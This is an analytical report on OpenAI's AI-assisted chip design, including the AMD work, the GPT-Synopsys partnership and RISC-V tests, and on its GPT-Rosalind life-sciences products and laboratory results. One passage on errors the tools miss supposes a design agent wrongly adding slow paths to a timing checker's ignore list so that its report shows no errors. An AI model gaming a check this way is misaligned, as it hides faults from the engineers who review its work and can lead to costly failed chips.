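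The same post also says that AI enabled the nine-month schedule by helping the team explore designs and by shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. This is plausible, because verification takes much of the effort in any chip project, and a model that writes tests and reads logs could save a lot of it. But OpenAI doesn't report how many hours AI saved or compare the project with a similar one done without AI. Public evidence therefore supports crediting the models with saving about a month, plus an unknown amount of time through everyday help with code and tests, but not with saving half the usual development time.

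AI may also be able to help a chip project more now than it helped Jalapeño, because the models of early 2025 were much weaker. OpenAI says a second generation of the chip is deep in development and a third is taking shape. Their timelines will be a better test of what AI can do if they are published with a clear starting date.

The models' contribution is easier to measure after tape-out, when engineers have to write the chip's software. A new chip needs kernels, which are small programs that carry out each operation efficiently on its hardware. In the August post, OpenAI reports that its engineers, using Codex with a model it calls GPT-Astra, took two months or less to get three open-weight models that weren't in the original plan running at high performance. For selected parts of one of those models, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing ones written by human experts,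 though OpenAI notes that the figure doesn't apply to the whole model. Unlike in the claim about nine months, OpenAI compares AI's work directly with people's work on the same task.

### AMD's processors

Jalapeño was a new design, and new designs often have room for improvement. The blocks that AMD gave OpenAI were harder to improve because AMD's engineers had been refining them for years. According to 郑, improving such a mature block by even 1% or 2% takes a great deal of engineering.

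OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog for circuits that calculate, control and move data in AMD's flagship GPU. Software from Synopsys, OpenAI's partner on GPT-Synopsys, checked that each change preserved the block's behaviour and estimated its effect on power, performance and area (PPA). OpenAI reports these results:

- PPA improved by up to 14% on important blocks of the GPU.
- The two companies made about a year's worth of engineering progress in less than five months.
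- AMD included some of the changes in a design that it recently sent for manufacture, and put others into the production files for later versions.
- On important blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU (the general-purpose processor in a computer), AMD verified PPA gains of less than 10%.

The 14% improvement is the best result on individual blocks of AMD's GPU, and both 郑 and 凤凰网 warn against treating it as a gain for the finished product. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) seems to apply the figure to the whole GPU in its headline.

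PPA also combines power, performance and area, and OpenAI hasn't published how much each one changed. One common formula divides performance by the product of power and area. By that formula, a block that runs at the same speed with 5% less power and 8% less area scores about 14% better, because 1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.92) is about 1.14. A block that runs 14% faster with the same power and area gets about the same score. A customer would notice the faster block much more than the smaller, lower-power one, if that block limited the chip's speed.

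The claim about a year's progress also depends on how quickly AMD's engineers would have improved the same blocks without OpenAI's models, and neither company has published that figure. If the estimate is right, the work went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. That speedup would apply to improving existing blocks, not to designing a whole GPU, which also involves architecture, layout, software and months of waiting for the factory.

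AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is stronger evidence than either number. A fault in one of the new circuits could set AMD back months and force it to pay for new masks, so its engineers had good reason to put the changes through their normal checks. At least some of the models' circuits are therefore probably correct and useful. We don't know from this how many proposals AMD rejected, or how much time its engineers spent sorting through them.

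There are no measurements from finished chips yet, although OpenAI has working silicon for Jalapeño. The gains for AMD's GPU are still estimates from design software, and power estimates in particular can change once a chip runs real programs.

### Tests on two small processors

AMD's blocks are secret, so outsiders can't repeat that work. OpenAI's experiments on public designs are closer to a normal scientific test, although OpenAI ran them itself. They used two open-source 32-bit processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both run RISC-V, a free instruction set (the list of basic commands that a processor understands).

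Each model had two kinds of task. In the first, it received a core's existing RTL and had to increase the core's throughput (the number of instructions completed per second). In the second, it received only a written specification and a template for the core's external connections, and had to design the core.

According to 郑, a design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. Any other design earned a score based on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle on programs the model hadn't seen, and how fast its clock could run, as estimated by Yosys, a free synthesis program. Hiding the programs was sensible because a model could otherwise have tuned its design to the test.

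Improving one part of the score can worsen the other. A core that completes one instruction every four cycles at 300 megahertz executes 75 million instructions a second. A redesign that completes four instructions every five cycles, but can only run at 250 megahertz, executes 200 million despite the slower clock. Other changes save cycles but put so much logic between two registers that the resulting drop in clock speed outweighs the gain.

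OpenAI scored 9,881 runs in all, covering five models and different token budgets. The main comparison gave each model about 112,000 tokens per run, or very roughly 84,000 words of reading and writing:

- GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores when improving existing RTL. On PicoRV32 its average was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model.
- All five models scored higher when they designed a core from the specification than when they improved the existing one.
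- Working from the specification, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on a normalised scale.

Doubling the score at the same token budget is a large improvement between two related models. GPT-6.2 was the best of the five at this task, despite its poor reception in the autumn.

The higher scores for designs from scratch are more surprising, since one might expect a working core to help. One explanation is that a model editing existing RTL has to work within earlier decisions about where data is held and which circuits control which, while a model starting from scratch can choose a better structure. PicoRV32 is an extreme case because it was designed to be small. It takes about four clock cycles per instruction on average, so a larger design can easily be faster.

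But the rules also made designing from scratch easier. The models could leave out features of the original cores that a real customer might need, such as performance counters and some additional instructions. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI acknowledges this. The area limit was also generous. A model could use ten times the area to gain speed without losing a point, whereas AMD would never accept a block 16 times larger.

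The scores also relied on clock speeds estimated before layout, so a design with impractically long wires could have scored well. OpenAI says future versions of the test need stricter functional requirements, tighter limits on area and a timing check after physical synthesis. The advantage of starting from scratch could shrink or disappear under these rules.

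## What is OpenAI selling to chip designers?

OpenAI took part directly in the Jalapeño and AMD projects, so neither shows what an ordinary chip company can buy. The product meant for those companies is GPT-Synopsys, which OpenAI announced on 30 September 2026 with Synopsys, the largest maker of chip-design software. It is a version of OpenAI's models that the two companies are training to operate Synopsys' electronic design automation (EDA) tools, which engineers use to design and check chips.

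GPT-Synopsys is not yet on general sale. The companies describe the current work as "early technology engagements" with unnamed leading chip companies. Other chip designers can already use OpenAI's general models through Codex or the API, and OpenAI's deployment engineers can help connect those models to design tools.

### The terms

The joint press release, which appears in full in Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, describes a multi-year agreement:

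- OpenAI licenses Synopsys' EDA tools to develop the model.
- The companies share the revenue and sell the product together.
- GPT-Synopsys runs on infrastructure that OpenAI hosts. It will also work with customers' own agent software and with Autopilot, Synopsys' platform for AI agents.
- Customers get the computing power, the model and the EDA licences in one bundle.
- The companies promise not to train the model on customers' data. They also promise to encrypt the data in storage and in transit, and to let customers control who can see it and how long it is kept.

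The release gives no price, launch date or revenue split. It calls the companies "preferred partners", which suggests that each can still work with the other's competitors.

In November 2023, Synopsys (2023) announced Synopsys.ai Copilot, an assistant it built on OpenAI's general models, which it accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI is now training a model on the tools themselves and will host it.

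### One task from start to finish

According to the release, an engineer will give GPT-Synopsys an objective, and agents will run the tools, interpret the results, make changes and repeat until they have something for the engineer to review. The companies haven't published an example, but a timing task might be to get a block of a chip to run at 2 gigahertz, which gives signals 500 picoseconds to get from one register to the next.

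1. The engineer gives the agent the block's design files, the 500-picosecond target and a power limit of 2 watts.
2. The agent runs a timing checker, such as Synopsys' PrimeTime. The slowest path takes 530 picoseconds.
3. The model reads the timing report and finds that a long wire causes much of the delay. It could move the cells at the two ends closer together, swap in faster cells that use more power, or rewrite the RTL to put less logic between the registers. It tries the first two.
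4. The agent runs the layout software again. The path now takes 490 picoseconds, but the faster cells have raised the block's power to 2.1 watts.
5. The model looks for paths with time to spare and gives them slower cells that use less power. After another layout run, the slowest path takes 498 picoseconds and the block uses 1.95 watts.
6. The agent repeats the timing check at other temperatures and voltages, and runs an equivalence checker to confirm that the block still does the same job.
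7. The engineer receives the changed files and the reports, and decides whether to accept the changes.

A general model connected to the same tools could attempt all of this, and according to the release, companies already work this way. The extra training should help most at the third step, where the model chooses what to try. Laying out a large block can take many hours, so a model that needs five attempts instead of twenty could save days. But the release contains no test results, so outsiders can't tell how much better GPT-Synopsys is than an ordinary OpenAI model with access to the same software.

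Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, told a Synopsys forum that work with hardware agents is much less straightforward than writing code, compiling it and testing it, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*.

### Why OpenAI needs Synopsys

OpenAI needs chip-design software for training, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens own most of what professional designers use. Free alternatives exist, but Yosys, the one OpenAI used in its experiments on small processors, gave only a pre-layout estimate of their speed.

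OpenAI's customers also need licences for EDA tools, and EDA companies usually limit how many copies a customer can run at once. That works well enough for human engineers, but an agent might try 30 layouts in parallel, which would require 30 licences. A bundle that includes licences removes this obstacle, although the customer still pays for them in the bundle's price.

Finally, OpenAI needs checks that factories trust. Before tape-out, a chip must pass sign-off, the final checks of its timing, power and layout. Factories certify particular EDA tools for each manufacturing process, which gives designers good reason to believe the tools' predictions about the finished chip. OpenAI could train a model to predict timing without them, but a factory would have no reason to accept the model's prediction in place of a certified tool's report.

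### What Synopsys gains and risks

Synopsys gets licence fees from OpenAI and a share of the product's sales. It may also sell more of its existing software, because agents can run tools day and night. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Details Growth Strategy and Long-term Financial Model at 2026 Investor Day* describes Synopsys's plans to charge for AI engineering by subscription and usage, so heavier use could raise revenue even if customers don't hire more engineers.

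Synopsys shares rose 10% the day after the announcement, according to Dunya News' *Synopsys shares jump 10% on strong growth outlook, OpenAI deal* (2026). But Synopsys had also forecast higher revenue and profit than analysts expected, planned to buy back about $1 billion of its shares and announced a deal with Amazon, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the OpenAI deal.

Synopsys risks becoming easier to replace. Engineers spend years learning one company's commands and conventions, which makes them reluctant to move to Cadence. If they instead give their instructions to a model that can operate both companies' tools, switching gets much easier. OpenAI would then have the closer relationship with the customer and could bargain for a larger share of the revenue.

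Synopsys has limited this risk by offering customers two alternatives to GPT-Synopsys. They can adopt the whole Autopilot platform or connect Synopsys' agents to their own AI platform. Both options let Synopsys keep selling agents as well as tools, and both compete with GPT-Synopsys for customers.

### Rival tools

Cadence's ChipStack is an agent that writes and checks RTL. It can run on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI may earn money from token use even when a customer chooses Cadence, Synopsys' main rival. It can also run on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models, which a chip company can keep on its own computers. GPT-Synopsys may operate its tools more skilfully because of its training, but ChipStack gives customers more choice over which model they use and where their data goes.

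Synopsys itself works with several other technology companies:

- Nvidia committed $2 billion to an investment in Synopsys as part of a partnership to bring AI and faster computing to its tools, according to MarketBeat (2025).
- Microsoft has a platform for AI-assisted research called Discovery, on which Synopsys has introduced what it calls the industry's first autonomous EDA workflows.
- AMD used Synopsys' tools to design its MI455X GPU. Synopsys (2026) describes how AMD tested the GPU's software on ZeBu, a machine that imitates a chip before the real one exists.

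The Microsoft project comes closest to competing with GPT-Synopsys because it also automates Synopsys' tools. AMD's use of ZeBu is ordinary EDA business, but it helps explain why Synopsys' software was a natural choice for checking the circuits that OpenAI's models changed for AMD.

Google has long used AI on its own chips. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google AI chip. Google later opened AlphaEvolve to some cloud customers, but as a general tool for improving algorithms. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted to design chips in-house for its own use. A chip company can still connect Claude or Gemini to its design tools, just as it can connect a general OpenAI model.

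### Would a chip company send its designs to OpenAI?

To use GPT-Synopsys, a chip company would have to send its unfinished designs, which are among its most valuable secrets, to computers hosted by OpenAI. OpenAI now designs a chip of its own, Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis argues that Jalapeño is a general inference chip, comparable to the flagship GPUs of Nvidia and AMD, and is not suited only to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also described it in June as built for language models "across the industry".

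OpenAI has replied that it has no plans to offer the chip, according to Axios. This removes only part of the conflict, because every Jalapeño that OpenAI installs in a data centre can replace a GPU it would otherwise have bought. Nvidia and AMD can therefore lose sales even if OpenAI never sells the chip.

The promises about data help, but they have gaps. Encryption in storage and in transit protects a design from thieves, but the model still has to read the design to work on it. The promise not to train on customer data is more important, because it should stop one customer's circuit from appearing in another's. The release does not mention any separation between the staff who support GPT-Synopsys and the team that designs Jalapeño. OpenAI asks deployment staff in its job adverts to pass on what they learn to researchers, so a cautious customer would want that separation in its contract.

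AMD's decision to let OpenAI's models work on its flagship processors is the best evidence that chip companies can get past these worries. But AMD has unusual reasons to trust OpenAI. The two companies agreed in October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD describes their relationship as "full-stack co-design". AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 10% of AMD's shares if it meets certain conditions, which OpenAI said was meant to align their interests. OpenAI therefore profits when AMD's chips do well, which gives AMD more protection than a chip company without such a deal.

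OpenAI's dependence on its suppliers also gives it a practical reason not to steal their designs. Jalapeño isn't designed for training models, and Ho told Axios that Nvidia and AMD would remain part of OpenAI's computing supply. Stealing a design from either would put that supply at risk. A start-up whose chips OpenAI doesn't buy has less reason to feel reassured by this.

Chip designers wouldn't avoid this conflict by going to another AI company, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips and Anthropic intends to. The chip industry has long lived with similar conflicts. Samsung manufactured processors for Apple's iPhones while selling competing phones, although Apple eventually moved the work to TSMC, which sells no phones. Chip companies will probably start by giving GPT-Synopsys older or less sensitive blocks, and the most secretive may insist on a model that runs on their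 own computers.

### Errors that the tools don't catch

*OpenAI научит ИИ самостоятельно проектировать чипы* (Antipov, 2026) describes GPT-Synopsys as a system that will work with chip design tools, where mistakes are too expensive. If a mistake in an advanced chip requires new masks, the masks alone can cost tens of millions of dollars.

The companies answer that Synopsys' tools check the model's work and an engineer reviews it. These checks work well for many errors. For instance, the timing checker will find a path that is too slow whether a person or a model caused it.

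It works less well if the model can change what the tools check. Engineers routinely give a timing checker a list of paths to ignore, because some signals don't need to arrive within one clock cycle. An agent that has to eliminate all timing errors could wrongly add a slow path to that list. The next report would show no errors, but the finished chip could fail. A customer can prevent this by locking the list or having an engineer approve every addition, but these reviews use up some of the time the agent saves.

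### How large is the market?

The EDA companies' revenue gives a rough idea of what chip designers spend on tools. Synopsys had revenue of $9.774 billion in the year to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Synopsys reports record quarterly, annual revenue as net income declines* (2026). That includes $3.03 billion from Ansys, an engineering simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025 and that also serves many other industries. Without Ansys, Synopsys' revenue was about $6.7 billion. Adding Cadence's 2025 revenue of about $5.3 billion gives a total of roughly $12 billion a year.

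This total includes some sales that aren't EDA, because both companies also sell ready-made circuit designs and Cadence sells some simulation software of its own. It also leaves out Siemens, which reports its EDA sales as part of a larger software business. The actual figure is probably about $10 billion to $14 billion.

If chip companies spent an extra 10% of a $12 billion tool budget on GPT-Synopsys, and OpenAI kept half, OpenAI would earn $600 million a year, or about 1.5% of its run rate of more than $40 billion.

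The market would be larger if GPT-Synopsys could take over some of the engineers' work, since salaries are another large cost of designing a chip. For every 100,000 engineers, at $200,000 a year each, a tenth of their time is worth $2 billion a year. Chip companies also have trouble hiring. Synopsys' *Advancing Chip Design with AI* puts the industry's shortage of workers at 15% to 30%, so some customers may want AI to do work they can't hire people to do.

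The market is also limited because only a few companies design the most advanced chips, and the largest can build their own AI tools. If two or three of them refuse to send their designs to OpenAI, it loses a large part of the market. Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys' chief executive, expects the partnership to "help more companies develop and accelerate advanced silicon". The group is already growing, since Amazon, Google and OpenAI itself all took up chip design after starting in other businesses, but many of the newcomers compete with OpenAI.

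Neither OpenAI nor Synopsys appears to have disclosed any revenue from GPT-Synopsys. Synopsys expects total revenue of about $11.15 billion in its 2027 financial year, but its published forecast doesn't give a figure for the product. EconoTimes' *Synopsys Reaffirms $11.1 Billion-$11.2 Billion Fiscal 2027 Revenue Outlook* (2026) reports that Synopsys may charge for AI by subscription, by use or by the customer's results, which suggests that it hasn't settled on one pricing method.

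For now, the only payment the agreement clearly requires is from OpenAI, for the tools it uses to develop the model. The companies announced GPT-Synopsys two months after July ended, so it can't explain the 32% rise in OpenAI's enterprise revenue. Once sales begin, the revenue OpenAI reports will depend on whether it counts Synopsys's share. If a customer pays OpenAI $10 million for the bundle and $4 million of that goes to Synopsys, OpenAI could report $10 million of gross revenue or $6 million net.

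## What does OpenAI offer the life sciences, and how well does it work?

OpenAI's main product for the life sciences is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug research. OpenAI launched the first model in April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. Unlike GPT-Synopsys, GPT-Rosalind is already on sale, but only to organisations that OpenAI approves. OpenAI and its partners have also tested other OpenAI models in laboratories, with some good results.

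### The products

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) offered the first model as a research preview to business customers in the United States. In June, OpenAI opened it to organisations worldwide. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and said that published prices would take effect on 5 October. GPT-Rosalind therefore probably added little to July's jump in enterprise revenue.

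OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page, sets out who can now use what. Together with OpenAI's announcements, it gives this range:

| Product | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Rosalind Research | The newest model, for advanced biological work | A limited set of organisations approved for the Research tier |
| GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | The previous model, for the same kind of work | Organisations approved for the Research tier |
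| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | The 5.5 model with extra safeguards, for reading papers, analysing data and planning experiments | Organisations approved for the Discovery tier |
| Rosalind Workbench | A workspace in Codex and ChatGPT with data viewers and guided steps for analysing DNA and RNA sequences | Users don't need GPT-Rosalind approval |
| Two life sciences plug-ins | They connect Codex to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, and process sequencing data | All Codex users |

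OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access to the models in October for academic laboratories, for now only those at American universities. A separate route, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, gives access to vetted developers and US government partners who work on defences against disease outbreaks and biological attacks.

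OpenAI specialises these models with extra training. According to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI built the June model by further training GPT-5.5, its general flagship at the time, and the two are about equally capable outside biology.

The customers OpenAI named in April include the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research organisation. Novo Nordisk joined them in June. In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps companies coordinate drug-development programmes (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes*, 2026).

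### From a disease to a drug

OpenAI puts the average time from discovering a target to approving a drug in the United States at roughly 10 to 15 years. A language model can help at each stage, but with different parts of the work:

1. **Choosing a target.** A target is usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers compare genetic studies, experiments and papers to decide which protein is worth attacking. A model can search all of these and point out where the evidence conflicts.
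2. **Finding a molecule.** Scientists look for a chemical or a protein that attaches to the target and changes how it behaves. A model can propose one itself or run specialised design software.
3. **Improving the molecule.** The first version is often too weak or too toxic, or the body breaks it down too quickly. Chemists make many variants, and a model can help predict which will be better and how to make them.
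4. **Testing in cells and animals.** A model can plan an experiment, check that it has the right controls and suggest why it failed.
5. **Testing in people.** Early trials mainly check safety, and later ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A model can draft trial plans and reports, but it can't make patients respond sooner.
6. **Applying for approval.** The company sends regulators its results and details of how it makes the drug. A model can draft parts of the application and check them against the data.

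OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind is most useful in early research, especially for understanding targets, reading literature and interpreting large biological datasets. Customers can use ordinary models and agents for trial and regulatory documents, as the company featured on OpenAI's Frontier page does.

OpenAI's June announcement, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, describes a typical session. One plug-in turns a scientist's records of tumour DNA found in patients' blood into an interactive notebook that shows the most common mutations. The scientist decides to look at KRAS G12C, a change to a single building block of a protein that controls cell growth. The other plug-in then collects research on drugs that block the mutated protein and on how tumours become resistant to them. The scientist can use a 3D viewer to inspect the mutation and the pocket where the drugs attach, and the model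 suggests what to do next.

This could save a scientist a lot of searching and switching between programs. Regulators had approved a drug against KRAS G12C by 2021, however, so this isn't an example of finding a new target.

### Is GPT-Rosalind much better than a general model?

In the June announcement, OpenAI compared the updated GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks that OpenAI itself introduced:

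| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| MedChemBench | The chemistry of designing drugs | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
| LabWorkBench | How changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

The specialised model does better on all three tests, but the gain is large only on LabWorkBench. That test is also the most relevant to daily laboratory work, and OpenAI used unpublished data for it, so neither model could have memorised the answers.

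OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, makes the difference look larger by advertising a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench. The June results account for almost all of this increase, since GPT-Rosalind scored about 6% higher and used 31% fewer tokens (1.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.54). The gain came mainly from using fewer tokens, and the model still scored below 22%.

GPT-Rosalind's lead of one to seven points could disappear when the next general model comes out, which is the problem BloombergGPT had. OpenAI has responded by continuing to retrain the model. It released versions in April and June and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) at the end of October.

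OpenAI also had Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies with AI, test the April model on unpublished RNA sequences. The model had to predict what a sequence does and write new ones, and the companies compared its results with 57 earlier scores by human experts. The model's best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for writing sequences.

These ranks are hard to interpret because they use the best of ten attempts. The best of ten expert scores drawn at random would land around the 91st percentile on average, while a typical score would be at the 50th. The comparison isn't exact, because the model's ten attempts probably varied less than the scores of different people. But the 84th percentile is only weak evidence that a single attempt would beat a typical expert.

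OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that many existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas real laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. In November, OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data.

GPT-Rosalind's largest published research project so far is an analysis of mouse brains. Scientists at Scripps Research and the company PerturbAI disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells. Nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents then compared the results with the scientific literature in 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that this comparison would take a person several months to a year, but they didn't time anyone doing it.

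Experts who didn't know which system had written each report preferred the many agents' reports to the alternative in 75% of evaluations. EconoTimes notes that this doesn't show the explanations are correct. For example, GPT-Rosalind suggested that a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease, affects how cells transport cholesterol, but this still has to be tested in a laboratory.

### Better proteins for making stem cells

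OpenAI's most striking laboratory result predates GPT-Rosalind and came from work with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that researches ageing. The companies wanted to improve the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. The natural versions typically convert fewer than 0.1% of cells and can take three weeks or more.

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and one of the four factors, SOX2, has 317 of them. Since each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible variants. OpenAI therefore trained a small model, GPT-4b micro, to propose promising ones. OpenAI started with a scaled-down GPT-4o and trained it on protein sequences, biological text and some 3D structures. Much of the data also described what a protein does and which other proteins it interacts with, so that scientists could ask for a sequence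 with particular properties.

Retro's scientists tested the proposals in human skin and connective-tissue cells. They looked for markers, which are molecules that appear as a cell becomes a stem cell. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) reports these results:

- More than 30% of the SOX2 variants in the screen produced key markers at higher rates than natural SOX2. In traditional screens, fewer than 10% usually succeed.
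- The SOX2 variants differed from the natural protein by more than 100 amino acids on average, whereas earlier researchers had mostly changed a few at a time.
- Nearly half of the variants of a second factor, KLF4, beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 screen. An earlier attempt by experts to improve KLF4 had produced one success out of 19.
- The best new proteins raised the expression of stem-cell markers more than 50-fold.

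The 50-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds because the natural factors work so badly. Rises from 0.1% to 5% and from 1% to 50% are both 50-fold. At day 10, the cells with natural factors showed no detectable late markers, so almost any success would have produced a huge ratio.

In a later, more informative test, the team used a different delivery method on cells from three donors over 50, and more than 30% of the cells began to show key markers within seven days. The resulting stem cells had normal chromosomes and could develop into all three basic tissue types in an embryo.

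OpenAI also reports that the new proteins helped cells repair damaged DNA, but the evidence is weaker. One of the new mixtures beat the natural factors with a p-value of 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time.

Retro and OpenAI repeated the main result with several donors and cell types, but their account doesn't describe a replication by an independent laboratory. Altman is an investor in Retro. Customers can't buy GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI developed for research and hasn't made broadly available.

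### Faster and cheaper laboratory methods

Other experiments tested whether a general model could improve everyday laboratory methods. In late 2025, OpenAI worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on molecular cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which copy them. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes to the procedure, scientists carried them out and gave it the results, and it then suggested further changes.

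OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that after several rounds, the cloning method was 79 times as efficient as the standard procedure the team started with. Cloning efficiency is roughly the number of correct copies a scientist gets from a given amount of DNA. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology*, GPT-5 changed the timing and temperature and added two proteins, RecA and gp32, in a combination nobody had explored before.

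This is good evidence that GPT-5 could have a useful new idea and learn from experiments. How much the new method helps a laboratory depends on the job. Someone who needs one correct piece of DNA may already get dozens of copies from the standard method, so more would make no difference. A team that wants to build a million variants of a gene would benefit a lot more.

In the next project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and GPT-5 received the measurements. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months with very little human help.

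The companies' preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the cost per gram of protein fell 40% below the best previous result, while protein per litre rose 27%. The higher yield alone would have cut the cost per gram by about 21%, so the mixture must also have become about 24% cheaper per litre.

The team used a fluorescent protein, which suits automation because a machine can measure the amount of protein from its brightness. A recipe that works for this protein may work less well for one that a drug company wants. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant.

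### Designing proteins that attach to a target

Many drugs are proteins that attach to a target and block it, so designing such proteins, called binders, is one of the most direct tests of a model's value to a drug company. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which tested whether its general models could design binders by reasoning and writing code.

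In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the 3D shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which designs to test. Laboratory tests done with the protein company Onava found that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this rate with the 19% that researchers reported when they introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models.

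The success rates were much higher when the models only had to write new sequences for existing proteins, which is easier because the original proteins already work. In one set, 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) attached to their targets. In another, 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies still attached to theirs.

OpenAI also ran MotifBench, a computer test of whether a designed protein contains a required structural feature. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a well-known model specialised for protein design. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than RFdiffusion. If the unreleased model's advantage holds in the laboratory, a general model will have outperformed a specialised one at protein design.

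Anthropic had taken a more practical approach three months earlier. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models the names of 16 target proteins, a computing budget and about 16,000 words of instructions for running a design project. Claude then researched the targets, chose where a binder should attach to each one, ran open-source design programs and selected 30 designs per target for each project.

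Two independent contract laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them. One target clumped and gave no usable results. For the other 15 targets, 27% of designs attached (354 of 1,320), and all but one target had at least one successful design. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. Claude's best RBX1 binder bound about 12 times as tightly as the competition's winner when a laboratory tested both on the same plate.

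Claude's 27% and GPT-6.2's 10.9% don't show that Claude knows more biology, because Claude could use specialised programs to create the shapes, while GPT-6.2 had to work them out itself. But a drug company wants proteins that work and has no reason to forbid those programs, so Anthropic's study is better evidence of a useful product. Blind testing by outside laboratories also makes the study more convincing. OpenAI's models may be able to do the same with the same programs.

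Attaching to a target is also an early step in developing a drug. A molecule that attaches can still fail because it provokes an immune reaction, doesn't reach the right tissue or has no effect on the disease.

### Why faster research may not mean more drugs

Nobody can simulate a human body well enough to replace a clinical trial, and trials for slowly progressing diseases take years. OpenAI estimates that it takes 10 to 15 years to get from choosing a target to an approved drug, so if GPT-Rosalind helped a company choose a target in 2026, the drug would be approved between 2036 and 2041.

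A drug might take 12 years to develop, with five of those before the first trial in people. If AI doubled the speed of that early research, the drug would arrive two and a half years sooner. That would be valuable to patients and the company, but it wouldn't change whether the drug works.

Historically, about one in ten drugs that enter human trials has won approval, so a company that can afford to test ten drugs should expect about one success. If AI gave the company 20 candidates, it could still test only ten without more money for trials. If AI instead helped it choose better candidates and raised the success rate to 15%, the same budget would produce 50% more approved drugs.

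Researchers may be able to choose better drug targets. Drugs often fail because the target matters less to the disease than researchers believed, and drugs whose targets have support from human genetics have succeeded about twice as often as others. GPT-Rosalind can help researchers find and weigh that kind of evidence. OpenAI similarly argues that gains in early discovery lead to better targets and stronger hypotheses later.

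But it's too early to know whether drugs chosen with GPT-Rosalind succeed more often. Mishal Patel, who leads AI for research at OpenAI's customer Novo Nordisk, welcomed "the opportunity to explore" how the model could support drug discovery, but didn't report any results. A share of drug profits therefore remains a long-term bet for OpenAI, of the kind for which Brockman's memo made an exception.

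### Who OpenAI lets in

Knowledge that helps a scientist make a vaccine can also help someone make a biological weapon. For example, a model that explains why a virus won't grow in the laboratory is useful to both. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-5.5's biological and chemical capability as "High", the level below "Critical" in its safety framework, and limits access to organisations it has checked.

Outside tests suggest the concern is reasonable. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention research organisation, tested OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks and did well at carrying out protein-design work. These tests measure knowledge and computer-based skills, so they don't show that a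 beginner could use the model to make a dangerous virus.

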